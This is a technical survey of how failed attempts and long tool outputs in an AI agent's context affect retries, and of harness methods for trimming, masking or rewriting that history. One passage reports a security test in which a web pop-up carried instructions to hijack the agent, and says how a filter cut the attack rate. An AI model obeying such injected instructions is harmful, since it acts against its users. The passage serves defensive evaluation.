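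A draft also makes the prompt longer, and Cheng and colleagues did not test neutral text of the same length. However, length is unlikely to be the main cause, because correct drafts generally improved accuracy. The Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, gives more direct evidence that the models reuse parts of the failed solution. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. After reading a wrong draft, models produced trees closer to the draft's tree than those they produced without it.

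Accuracy still fell on most of the benchmarks when Cheng and colleagues told the models that the draft was incorrect and warned them not to copy its answer. In cases where a model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. An error message may therefore not prevent the failed attempt it describes from lowering some models' accuracy.

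### Failed actions in an agent's history

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied agents that do receive error messages. They measured the share of the history that failures occupy:

error token density = tokens in failed actions and their feedback ÷ all tokens in the history

A failed action here is one that the tool or environment rejects, such as a malformed call or a command to pick up an object that is not there. An action that runs properly but is useless does not count.

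The density depends on how much text each failure returns as well as on the number of failures. In the flight example, the two rejected form submissions took up 10,400 of 45,600 tokens, a density of 23%. If the harness had returned a 30-token error message each time instead of the whole form, the density would have been about 1%.

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, where an agent moves around a simulated house by typing commands. Its success rate was 40.1% in runs with a density of zero, 12% to 17% at densities between zero and 40%, and 6.7% at densities of 40% or more. Stronger models also showed a gap. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without failed actions and 33.3% of runs with at least one.

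These figures, like those on run length, are weak evidence of cause, because hard tasks lead to both more rejected actions and fewer successes. A stuck agent may also repeat an invalid command until it reaches the limit of 20 turns.

#### Inserting and deleting failures

To test for a causal effect, Wang and colleagues paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and continued each one from the same state, with the same number of actions left but different histories. In one version they inserted one to three failed turns, each consisting of an invalid action that changed nothing in the house and its error message. In another they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unedited history.

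| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Extra cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Half | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Half | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | A quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Half | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

In every case, failed turns lowered the completion rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns did. This is the clearest evidence that recorded failures harm an agent beyond the space they take, and for a model that completes about 31% of these tasks, the loss is worth avoiding. The drop from neutral text grew steadily as more turns were inserted, but the extra drop from failures did not. With three turns inserted, neutral text alone accounted for about two thirds of the loss.

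Three repeats at the quarter-way point gave almost the same figures. They used the same tasks, so they show that the measurement is stable but not that the result would hold for other tasks. The setting is also limited, because the runs were short and the model could write at most 256 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also deleted failed turns that the agent itself had produced. Deleting the latest one raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These gains combine the effect of removing the failures with the effect of shortening the history. The two results also come from different sets of runs, because only runs with at least two failed turns could have two deleted.

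Deleting two failed attempts from the history helped far more than inserting two hurt. One possible reason is that runs with several real failures include agents caught in a loop, and deleting the failures can break the loop. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) documents that agents built on small models often repeat a call they have just seen fail.

#### Training agents to fail less often

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to train agents to make fewer invalid calls. In ordinary reinforcement learning for agents, the model attempts each task several times and the training favours the attempts that succeed. They added a second score for the share of tool calls in an attempt that were valid. For each score, they calculated how far an attempt stood above or below the average for the same task, and then combined the two:

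A = (1 − λ) × A(success) + λ × A(valid calls)

The weight λ was 0.17 for ALFWorld and 0.5 elsewhere. The second term lets the model learn even from a task on which every attempt fails, because some attempts contain fewer invalid calls than others.

This method averaged a 41.4% success rate over three training runs with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, compared with 31.2% for training on success alone. Average density fell from 8.6% to 2.6%. On mathematics problems that the model could solve with Python code, success rose from 55.1% to 58.4% and density fell from 0.8% to 0.6%. Success improved in all six combinations of model and environment, with the largest gain where density fell most.

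The method appears to work, but the results don't show that cleaner histories caused the improvement, because a model that learns to make valid calls is also better at the task itself. On the mathematics problems, failures took up less than 1% of the history to begin with, so removing a quarter of them is unlikely to explain a three-point gain. The ALFWorld comparison may also overstate the method's benefit, because training on success alone left the model no better than it was before training.

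### Retries and a model of contamination

The harm could be greater when an agent fails a whole task and tries again with the failed attempt still in its history. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, describes this with a simple probability model. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁, because the earlier failure contaminates the context. The agent fails K times in a row only if it fails the first attempt and then all K − 1 later ones, so its chance of succeeding within K attempts is

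1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang applies this to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on a benchmark of software repairs called SWE-bench Verified. Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. With p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113, the model gives

1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 0.812

If the three attempts had been independent, each with a 76.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.239³ = 0.986. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to contamination and reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001.

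Yang calculated p₁ from the same 81.2% that the model is supposed to explain, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. Some value of p₁ would have exactly fitted any three-attempt result between 76.1% and 100%. Yang also assumes eight steps per task and concludes that contamination raises the error rate per step from 3.4% to 23.9%, but this sevenfold increase depends on the fitted p₁.

A model without contamination fits just as well. Suppose the agent can solve 81.2% of the tasks, with a 93.7% chance of success on each attempt, and can never solve the rest. One attempt then solves 0.812 × 0.937 = 76.1% of all tasks, and three attempts solve 0.812 × (1 − 0.063³) = 81.2%. The second attempt at a failed task succeeds only about 20% of the time, because the agent can't solve most of the tasks left after the first attempt. Retries can therefore look much worse than first attempts even if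 the failed history does no harm.

This alternative has two parameters fitted to two results, so its fit isn't evidence for it either. But the two explanations predict different results in cases for which Yang had no data.

| Attempts allowed | Contamination | Some tasks beyond the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two, keeping the history | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Three, keeping the history | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Ten, keeping the history | 91.9% | 81.2% |
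| Three, each starting clean | 98.6% | 81.2% |

The last row suggests that the most useful test is a clean restart, a new attempt with no record of the failed one. If contamination were the whole explanation, clean restarts would solve nearly every task.

Yang's own data make that unlikely. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made five fresh attempts at each task. They solved 49.5% and 44.1% of the tasks, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7% and 79.0%. These gaps are twice as large as Verdent's, even though no attempt had a failed history in its context. Yang attributes them to differences in task difficulty, which the model leaves out. Verdent's tasks also differ in difficulty, so this could explain some or all of its gap. Yang's claim that clearing the context before a retry always helps follows from the assumption that p₁ is lower than p₀, which the data do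 not test.

### Evidence from frontier agents

For agents that control robots, a record of failed attempts can help much more often than it hurts. *LEAF* (2026) compares paired runs in which the agent either keeps or loses the record of its earlier attempts. Among tasks with a single cause of failure, 20% succeeded only with the record and 1% only without it.

The tasks help to explain why. In one of them, a transparent lid blocks the way, and fresh agents that knew only that the last attempt had failed left the lid on again. Frontier models could usually carry out the repair once they knew the cause, so the main difficulty was finding it, and a record of what happened can help with that. The failed turns that Wang and colleagues inserted into ALFWorld were invalid actions that changed nothing, so they probably gave the agent much less to learn from. Whether a failure helps or harms may depend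 largely on how much it reveals about the task.

It is unknown how much recorded failures harm frontier reasoning models working as agents, if at all. The experiments that held length equal tested models on running sums, where the effect disappeared with reasoning, and tested Qwen3-8B on short household tasks. Cheng and colleagues found small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on single mathematics problems without tools. None of these experiments compares failures with neutral text in the history of a current frontier agent, or in a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a few old errors would be a tiny share of what the model reads.

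## Deciding what to carry into a retry

When a call or a whole attempt fails, the harness decides what the model will see on its next try. It has five main options:

- Keep the record of the failure word for word.
- Delete the record, so that the model starts clean.
- Replace the record with a short description.
- Carry over only the work product, such as edited code.
- Keep the whole record, but return the files, website or robot to their starting state.

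In most experiments that tested deleting a failed attempt before a retry, agents that knew nothing of the failure did worse than agents that kept some information about it, although Yang's retry model supports deletion. The amount and form of information an agent needs depend on the language model and the failure.

### Why small models repeat a failed call

The main evidence for rewriting failed calls comes from very small models. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan tested six of them, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding a contact or creating a calendar event. Each test stopped partway through a task and supplied a faulty call, such as one with a missing argument. Gumaan then calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that call, with and without the failure in its history:

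corrective gain = log P(call | history without the failure) − log P(call | history with the failure)

A positive gain means that the record discourages a repeat of the failed call. The average gain, summed over every token in the call, was −17.4, and it was negative for all six models, meaning a repeat became more likely. The gain per token was about −1.03, so the record made each token about e^1.03, or 2.8, times as likely on average. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The record raised the failed call's probability among these four from 0.06 to 0.54.

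To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. The log-probability of a repeat still rose by 14.5, which is 83% of the total increase, so most of the effect came from the presence of the call's wording. Marking the call as failed raised the probability slightly more, perhaps because the message named the tool and the argument again. In a second setting, where three of the models repaired short Python programs, real error messages made a repeat slightly less likely, but the wording of the failed program made it much more likely.

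Making error messages shorter or more detailed made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call in the error message made the agent slightly more likely to repeat it, and a second identical failure made another repeat much more likely.

### What each remedy changed

Gumaan next had the harness replace the failed call with a description based on its own error data, such as a note that creating an event had failed because an argument was badly formatted. This removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call rather than explaining the error. An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability almost unchanged.

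Those measurements all concern a single fixed moment in a task. To study full runs, Gumaan let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. This test added another remedy, a ban that prevented the model from generating any call that had already failed.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks completed | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
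|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept it and added a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the record and banned the call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used both the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the record | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed call multiplied exact repeats of it by 2.6, because deletion restored the history that had produced it. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the same input gives the same output. An agent that samples tokens randomly could write a different call after a deletion, so Gumaan limits the finding to greedy decoding.

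Fewer repeats did not lead to more completed tasks. The instruction was the only change that clearly raised the success rate, by 17 percentage points, or four of the 24 tasks. It had no statistically clear effect on repeats, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the gain. The ban sometimes produced nonsense. In one run, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Another 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call, which no method of recording failures would fix.

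### Carrying over edited code

A failed attempt at a longer task can leave useful work behind. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a system that stops a coding agent when it looks likely to fail and offers its code edits to a fresh run. A small monitor model reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps, then estimates the chance of failure. If the monitor raises an alarm, a new run starts without the old history. The new agent receives a note that an earlier attempt's edits are available and may be correct, incomplete or wrong, along with a request to reproduce the bug first. It can view, apply or remove the edits with a command.

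Some alarms are false, so the builder sets a false-alarm budget, the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor may stop. A larger budget catches more failures but also interrupts more successes. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-27B, which fixed 66.6% of the bugs without any intervention. With a budget of 25%, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

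| | Clean restart | Restart with the edits on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs that would have failed | 114 | 114 |
| Of these, fixed by the retry | 23 | 33 |
| Stopped runs that would have succeeded | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, lost in the retry | 22 | 7 |
| Net change in bugs fixed | +1 | +26 |
| Final share of bugs fixed | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens compared with ordinary runs | 18.2% | 43.8% |

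Clean restarts broke almost as many runs as they repaired. Offering the edits produced 25 more fixes, but 15 of those came from false alarms, where the first attempt was already heading for a correct answer. Much of the benefit therefore comes from limiting the harm done by the monitor's mistakes. The gain should be smaller for a builder who retries only after a confirmed failure.

The token figures already subtract what the monitor saves by stopping runs early. Offering the edits uses more tokens because the old run has to continue after the alarm until it has gone five steps without changing any code. When the researchers stopped it immediately, the retries failed on 18.8% of the false alarms instead of 8.8%, so some of the advantage comes from letting the first attempt finish its repair. A 10% budget gave 69.8% for 30.3% more tokens. A 5% budget catches too few failures for retries to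 help much, but abandoning the stopped runs saves 20.4% of all tokens. Two other models also gained three to four points from restarts with edits, but the advantage over clean restarts wasn't statistically significant for either model.

### Transcripts and written lessons

Wang, Lyu and colleagues passed on edits instead of a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries drew the new run back into the old reasoning, but their main comparison did not include a summary. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, although their agent could take only eight steps per attempt. They collected 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs by GPT-5.4 mini and retried each one from the original code with five kinds of information.

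| What the retry received | Bug fixed | Bug fixed and no other test broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| A shortened transcript | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| A lesson that the model wrote from that transcript | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Test results that a program extracted | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| The lesson and the test results | 39.8% | 30.9% |

Retries given any kind of information did better than retries given none, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The order is different in the right-hand column because retries that had seen the old test output more often broke something else. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the output encouraged patches aimed only at those tests. The lesson showed no clear advantage over the transcript and needed an extra model call.

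A follow-up with 156 of the failures tested whether the transcript helped only because learning of the failure made agents try harder. Agents told only that the last attempt had failed fixed 31% of the bugs, compared with 28% for agents told nothing and 43% for agents given the transcript. The 12-point advantage of the transcript over the news of failure alone was significant, so the details of the failure seem to matter. In the main experiment, 31% of retries with no information ended without any code changes, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript.

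In 80 of the 181 cases, the choice of what to carry over made no difference to whether a retry worked. All five retries failed in 63 of these cases and succeeded in the other 17.

### Keeping the full record

The strongest case for keeping everything comes from the robot tasks in *LEAF*. Each of its 40 simulated tasks contains a hidden obstacle that defeats the usual approach. In one, a key turns only anticlockwise, but most agents first try to turn it clockwise. *LEAF* tested every task with two scripted robots, and the one that knew about the obstacle succeeded while the one that took the usual approach failed.

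On most tasks, the scene resets after a failed attempt, with the same obstacle in the same place. The standard approach will therefore fail again, but the agent now has information from the first failure that it could not have had at the start. If a key stalled when turned clockwise, for example, the agent can try turning it the other way.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on its first attempt in 45 of 102 test cases that reset in this way. For the other 57, the researchers allowed two more attempts and varied how much of the record the agent kept.

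| What the agent kept | Recovered, of 57 | Success within three attempts, of all 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 36 | 79.4% |
| The robot's readings, camera images and verdicts | 29 | 72.5% |
| Camera images only | 22 | 65.7% |
| Nothing | 14 | 57.8% |

Retrying with no memory produced 14 recoveries, and including the full history added 22 more. The observations alone, without the agent's commands or reasoning, accounted for 15 of those 22. This suggests that a record can be useful without the agent's own words, which small models tend to copy. The difference between observations alone and full history was not statistically significant.

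Full history helped less when the agent could not work out why it had failed. In the task with the transparent lid, four models left the lid on in all 36 attempts. In another task, a card with a hidden weight at one end tips off a shelf if the heavy end comes out first. After seeing this happen, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. In a separate test on eight of the harder tasks, Opus 5.5 recovered from 43% of failures when it learned only that the last attempt had failed, and from 93% when the researchers also told it the hidden cause.

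### Returning to a checkpoint

In software, going back to the start can destroy finished work. *AgentRewind* lets an agent choose an earlier checkpoint to return to. The harness restores the files and the history to that point and adds a note on what the abandoned attempt revealed. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering assignments, then removed one part of the method at a time.

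| What happened after the agent got stuck | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Continued from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restored files and history, with a note | 87.8% |
| Restored files but kept the full history, with a note | 65.9% |
| Restored files and history, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restored history but kept the changed files, with a note | 43.9% |

Restoring the files but keeping the full history did much worse here than restoring both. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that abandoned actions and conclusions interfere with later decisions. The history would also describe file changes that the harness had since undone, which could mislead the agent about its current position. In *LEAF* the whole scene returns to its start, so the agent has less to mix up.

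One of their examples shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and produce a catalogue of data files without altering six deliberately faulty ones. It repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which could overwrite the faulty files. Starting over with notes restored the files but discarded the repair, and none of 26 such restarts met every requirement. Returning to a checkpoint from just before the catalogue program ran kept the repair and restored the files, and the agent finished the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, full restarts with notes succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 78.7% for continuing from the current state and 83.1% for returning to a checkpoint.

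### When the agent misreads its failure

A note's usefulness depends on how well the agent understands what went wrong. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LongPuzzleBench* with a puzzle in which the player moves screws between holes to release boards. If the player fills the last free hole without releasing a board, the level becomes impossible to finish. The game gives no warning, and further clicks do nothing.

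The researchers took 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, restarted the level and let the agent retry with no record, with its full history, or with a summary it had written. None of these 72 retries completed the level, nor did any of 54 more in a repeat that included two related models. In 79% of retries, the agent ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Agents with the full history did so at least as often as agents with no record.

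In all 24 summaries, the agent attributed its failure to missed clicks or missing observations. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it gave instructions to resume the failed attempt. Every condition scored zero, so the experiment cannot rank the three kinds of memory, but it shows that an agent can pass its own misunderstanding on to the next attempt.

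### Matching the choice to the failure

Part of the disagreement between these results comes from the strength of the models. In one model family Gumaan tested, the corrective gain went from −23.9 at 135 million parameters to −13.9 at 1.7 billion, so the larger model copied less. In *LEAF*, stronger models benefited more from their history. Compared with retries without memory, history added 24.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 21.6 for Opus 5.5, but 12.7 for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. No one has repeated Gumaan's measurement on frontier models. Until someone does, removing the exact wording of failed calls is a sensible precaution for a small model. A strong model probably loses more than it gains if the harness deletes its observations.

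The sampling method determines whether a clean restart can go differently. Ye and colleagues sampled with the usual amount of randomness, and 29.8% of retries succeeded with no information carried over. Zhuang and colleagues used greedy decoding, and restoring everything without a note did worse than carrying on. Their result, from a much larger model than Gumaan's, fits Gumaan's explanation that the same context leads to the same action, although Zhuang and colleagues did not test that explanation directly. If a harness deletes a failure under greedy decoding, it needs to change something else in the context.

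What to carry forward also depends on whether the failure reveals its cause. An invalid command in ALFWorld reveals little, but a stalled key rules out one direction, so the observation is worth keeping. When a failure gives no clue, as with the puzzle, more history is unlikely to help, and the agent needs new information from the user or from a test it has not run.

*LEAF* turns this into a rule for retries. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what it did and what it observed, then changes at least one named choice, such as which end of an object to grip. Adjusting the speed or force does not count. With this and four other rules, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%, and the model used about 30% fewer tokens. The other rules, which cover testing assumptions and rechecking finished steps, may account for part of the improvement.

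### Rewriting three login errors

Suppose the agent in the flight example now has to sign in to the user's airline account to book flight B. It submits the saved username and password three times, and each time the site returns the login page with the same error. If the page takes 4,000 tokens and each turn adds 200 tokens of reasoning and tool call, the three failures occupy 12,600 tokens. The harness could replace them with one line of about 40 tokens:

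> Sign-in failed 3 times with the saved username and password. Each time the site returned "Details not recognised". The agent has not yet tried the account's email address in place of the username.

The line describes the attempt in ordinary words and leaves out the exact call, so a small model has nothing to copy. It keeps the number of attempts because many sites lock an account after several failures. It includes the error once, without a claim that the password is wrong, since a mistyped username could produce the same message. The untried option changes a specific choice, so the agent can do something other than submit the same details a fourth time.

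The harness can write the first two sentences from its log without calling a model. The third needs a model or a list of alternatives from the developer. Because the three turns are the most recent, replacing them leaves the earlier history unchanged and still covered by the prompt cache.

After some errors, the agent can't tell whether the action failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the example of a payment that succeeds but whose reply is lost, so a retry pays twice. Restoring the agent's files would not undo the first payment. If this happened while the agent was booking flight B, the line should state that the agent sent one payment request, received no reply, and has not yet checked whether the booking exists.

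## Trimming web pages and tool results

Trimming can remove a line the agent needs, but it can't introduce a false statement, as rewriting the failed sign-ins as a note can. A harness can trim an observation before the agent sees it, a few turns later, or when the window is nearly full.

| Method | What the harness does | What survives | How the agent recovers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page filter | Removes lines that look irrelevant before the page enters the history | The selected lines | Loads the page again without the filter, if the harness allows it |
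| Cap | Cuts each result at a fixed length | The beginning | Asks for the next part |
| Head and tail | Cuts the middle out of a long result | The beginning and the end | Asks for the missing lines |
| Placeholder | Replaces older results with a short marker | Reasoning, tool calls and recent results | Repeats the call |
| Sliding window | Deletes whole turns beyond the last few | Instructions and recent turns | Works out again which call to make |
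| Discard-all | Deletes all earlier calls and results at a threshold | The instructions and the user's request | Starts again |

### Filtering a page before the agent reads it

FocusAgent (Kerboua et al.) puts a small language model between the browser and the agent. At each step, the harness numbers the lines of the page's accessibility tree and sends them to the small model with the user's goal. The small model replies with the ranges of lines to keep. The harness deletes the other lines, notes how many it removed and passes the remaining lines to the agent.

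The small model is told to keep a line when in doubt. On 114 WebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 52.6% of the time with this instruction, 47.8% when the small model was told to discard freely, and 39.5% when it had no instruction about what to do when in doubt.

The main tests used GPT-4.1 as the agent and compared two filter models with a crude alternative, a 5,000-token limit on the prompt. The costs are for the whole benchmark.

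| Benchmark | Whole page | 5,000-token limit | GPT-4.1-mini as filter | GPT-5-mini as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena L1 | 53.6%, $55.60 | 44.5%, $28.30 | 51.5%, $45.10 | 53.2%, $38.10 |
| WebArena | 36.5%, $59.00 | 29.1%, $43.50 | 32.3%, $44.00 | 39.6%, $46.20 |

The success rates have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so GPT-4.1 did about as well with the GPT-5-mini filter as with the whole page. On WorkArena, that filter removed 61% of the page tokens but cut the cost by only 31%, because the filter still has to read the full page. With GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost four to five points on each benchmark, mostly because the filter returned too little of the page. Qwen3-235B, a weaker agent, gained 11 points on WorkArena with the GPT-5-mini filter but did not improve on WebArena.

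Ordinary keyword search did as well as FocusAgent on WorkArena and cost less. It split each page into 400-token pieces, kept the ten that best matched the goal and the agent's past actions, and scored 53.3% for $34.30. With 200-token pieces it scored only 45.8%, so the piece size needs tuning, which FocusAgent does not require.

A filter can also hide whatever is blocking the agent. In one security test, a pop-up contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. A version of FocusAgent with an added security warning cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 90% to 1%, largely by removing the pop-up from the text. This also removed the close button, so the pop-up stayed open over the page and the agent completed only 2% of its tasks.

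A filter can also slow the agent down. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) adapted FocusAgent to raw HTML, with a much larger model as the filter. Filtering took 106 seconds per page on WorkArena, while an agent that read the unfiltered page needed 66 seconds for the entire step. They also had a language model evolve a pruning program from examples of page elements that agents had needed. The program ran in a tenth of a second and cut the step to 30 seconds, and the agent kept 84% of its original success rate. But the elements that mattered differed between benchmarks, so such a program mainly suits an agent that works on the same site every day.

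### Capping a single result

The 5,000-token limit cut each page from the bottom until the prompt fitted. On WorkArena it removed less text than the GPT-5-mini filter (44% against 61%) but lowered the agent's score by nine points. A line's position on a web page is a poor predictor of whether the agent will need it.

A length cap does less damage when the agent can request more of the text. In the search harness used in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the agent can read a long document in parts. The tool that opens a page accepts a starting line and a number of lines, and another tool finds an exact phrase within a page.

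Keeping the head and tail makes more sense for program output. A test log often has the command at the top and the failures at the bottom, with thousands of routine lines in between. In either case, the harness should mark the cut and state how much is missing, or the agent may take the fragment for the whole result.

### Replacing old results with placeholders

In observation masking, the harness replaces a tool result with a short marker once the agent has acted on it, and leaves the surrounding reasoning and tool calls in place. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summarisation in SWE-agent on the 500 repairs of SWE-bench Verified. The masking version kept the results of the previous ten turns, so at turn 30 the agent could read the results of turns 20 to 29. It replaced older results with lines such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity."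 The summarising version also kept the last ten turns and condensed 21 older turns at a time.

| Model | Full history | Placeholders | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
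| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Placeholders roughly halved the cost per task in four of the five setups, and summaries were no more accurate overall. Summaries cost more partly because generating them took up to 7% of the total, and partly because they led to longer runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average run lasted 52 turns with summaries and 44 with placeholders. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces success, but in the last row of their results, both did significantly worse than the full history, which also gave Gemini its best score.

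The right number of results to keep depends on the harness. On 50 of the tasks, a window of ten turns made OpenHands perform much worse, and it needed a window of 58 to match summarisation. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect this is because SWE-agent deletes retries after syntax errors while OpenHands keeps them. If so, failed attempts were taking up turns in the window that could have held useful results.

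A combination of the two methods hid old results behind placeholders from the start and summarised only after 43 turns had built up. On 50 tasks, it cost 7% less than placeholders alone and 11% less than summaries alone. With the original setting of 21 turns, it raised costs instead.

In web search, placeholders have helped some agents a great deal and others not at all. Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the results from the last five turns, along with every tool error so that the agent could still correct its mistakes. On BrowseComp-Plus with their best search engine, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 62.9% to 74.6%, but the strongest agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, fell from 80.7% to 79.6%. All the agents made more tool calls, with increases of 20 to 92 per question. The harness gave every page a fixed number and stored it outside the context, so an agent could reopen a hidden page without searching for it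 again.

A placeholder works best if the agent has already written down what it needed from the result. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) tested an agent that had to accumulate a value over a long chain of steps. When results were hidden after five steps but the agent's own notes were kept, all ten runs succeeded, compared with 7 of 30 with the plain full history. A different prompt raised the full-history agent's score to 26 of 30, so the notes may have mattered more than the hiding.

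The wording of the placeholder can also help. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) built a program that replaces old file contents with a marker giving the file's path, its size and advice to read it again if needed. Models followed the advice without further instruction. If the agent asks for a file again, the program keeps that file in the context unless its contents change.

Mason replayed recorded sessions with 1.4 million simulated deletions and found that the agent requested deleted content again in 0.0254% of cases. This rate understates how often an agent would need deleted content, because the recorded agents still had it in their context and had little reason to request it. In a live session of 681 turns under extreme pressure, the agent repeatedly fetched content that the program had just removed.

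### Sliding windows and CliffCompaction

A sliding window deletes whole turns, including the tool calls. In the flight example, a window of two turns would drop flight A's price and any record that the agent looked it up. Sliding windows can also cost more than they save, because each move breaks the prompt cache. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that a sliding window of 16,000 tokens made two coding agents 7% and 9% more expensive than keeping everything, although the agents' success rates were slightly higher than with the other three methods tested.

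CliffCompaction avoids this by leaving the history alone until it reaches a threshold and then cutting it sharply. The system prompt, the user's first message and the most recent turns stay whole. In the older turns, the harness

- cuts each piece of reasoning to 300 characters;
- reduces each tool call to a signature of at most 150 characters, such as the tool's name and the file it read;
- keeps tool results of up to 500 characters and drops longer ones.

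The harness never shortens text that it has already shortened. Suppose the first pass condenses turns 1 to 40 and the agent then works through turns 41 to 80. The second pass discards what was left of turns 1 to 40 and condenses only turns 41 to 80, from their original text. This prevents the gradual distortion that can occur when a model summarises its own summaries. However, anything from the first 40 turns, including a correction the user made in a second message, survives only if the agent repeated it later.

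Nguyen and colleagues tested thresholds of 16,000 and 8,000 tokens, among others. The dollar figures are average costs per task.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | 16,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 | 59.2%, $0.40 | 61.4%, $0.19 | 50.0%, $0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM 5.1 | 49.8%, $0.54 | 54.3%, $0.27 | 44.9%, $0.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6 | 73.9%, $0.19 | 71.9%, $0.17 | 67.6%, $0.18 |
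| SWE-bench Verified, GLM 5.1 | 71.4%, $0.25 | 69.3%, $0.15 | 65.1%, $0.13 |

At 16,000 tokens, the method halved the cost on Terminal-Bench. Success rates there also rose, but that gain is less certain because the full-history scores varied by more than three points between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, both models scored about two points lower. At 8,000 tokens, every score fell, and Kimi K2.6 cost more on Terminal-Bench than it had at 16,000.

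The most striking result is on KernelBench, where the agent rewrites programs for graphics processors to make them faster. Kimi K2.7 achieved an average speedup of 1.30 times with its full history. With CliffCompaction, it reached 2.23 times after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400. Almost all of the full-history runs filled their 256,000-token window, at a median of 99 steps, so the gain comes largely from having room to continue. Summarisation also made room and reached 3.47 times for slightly less money. A sliding window reached 2.86 times at more than twice the cost.

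### Deleting by episode

The methods so far choose what to delete by age or length. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes Context Window Lifecycle (CWL), in which the agent labels its work as it goes and the harness uses the labels to choose what to delete. The agent uses a tool to mark the start and end of each episode. An exploratory episode gathers information, and the agent closes it with a short description of what it learned. An action episode changes something, and the agent opens it by naming the exploratory episodes it depends on. For example, when booking flight B, the agent would name the episode in which it read the baggage rules.

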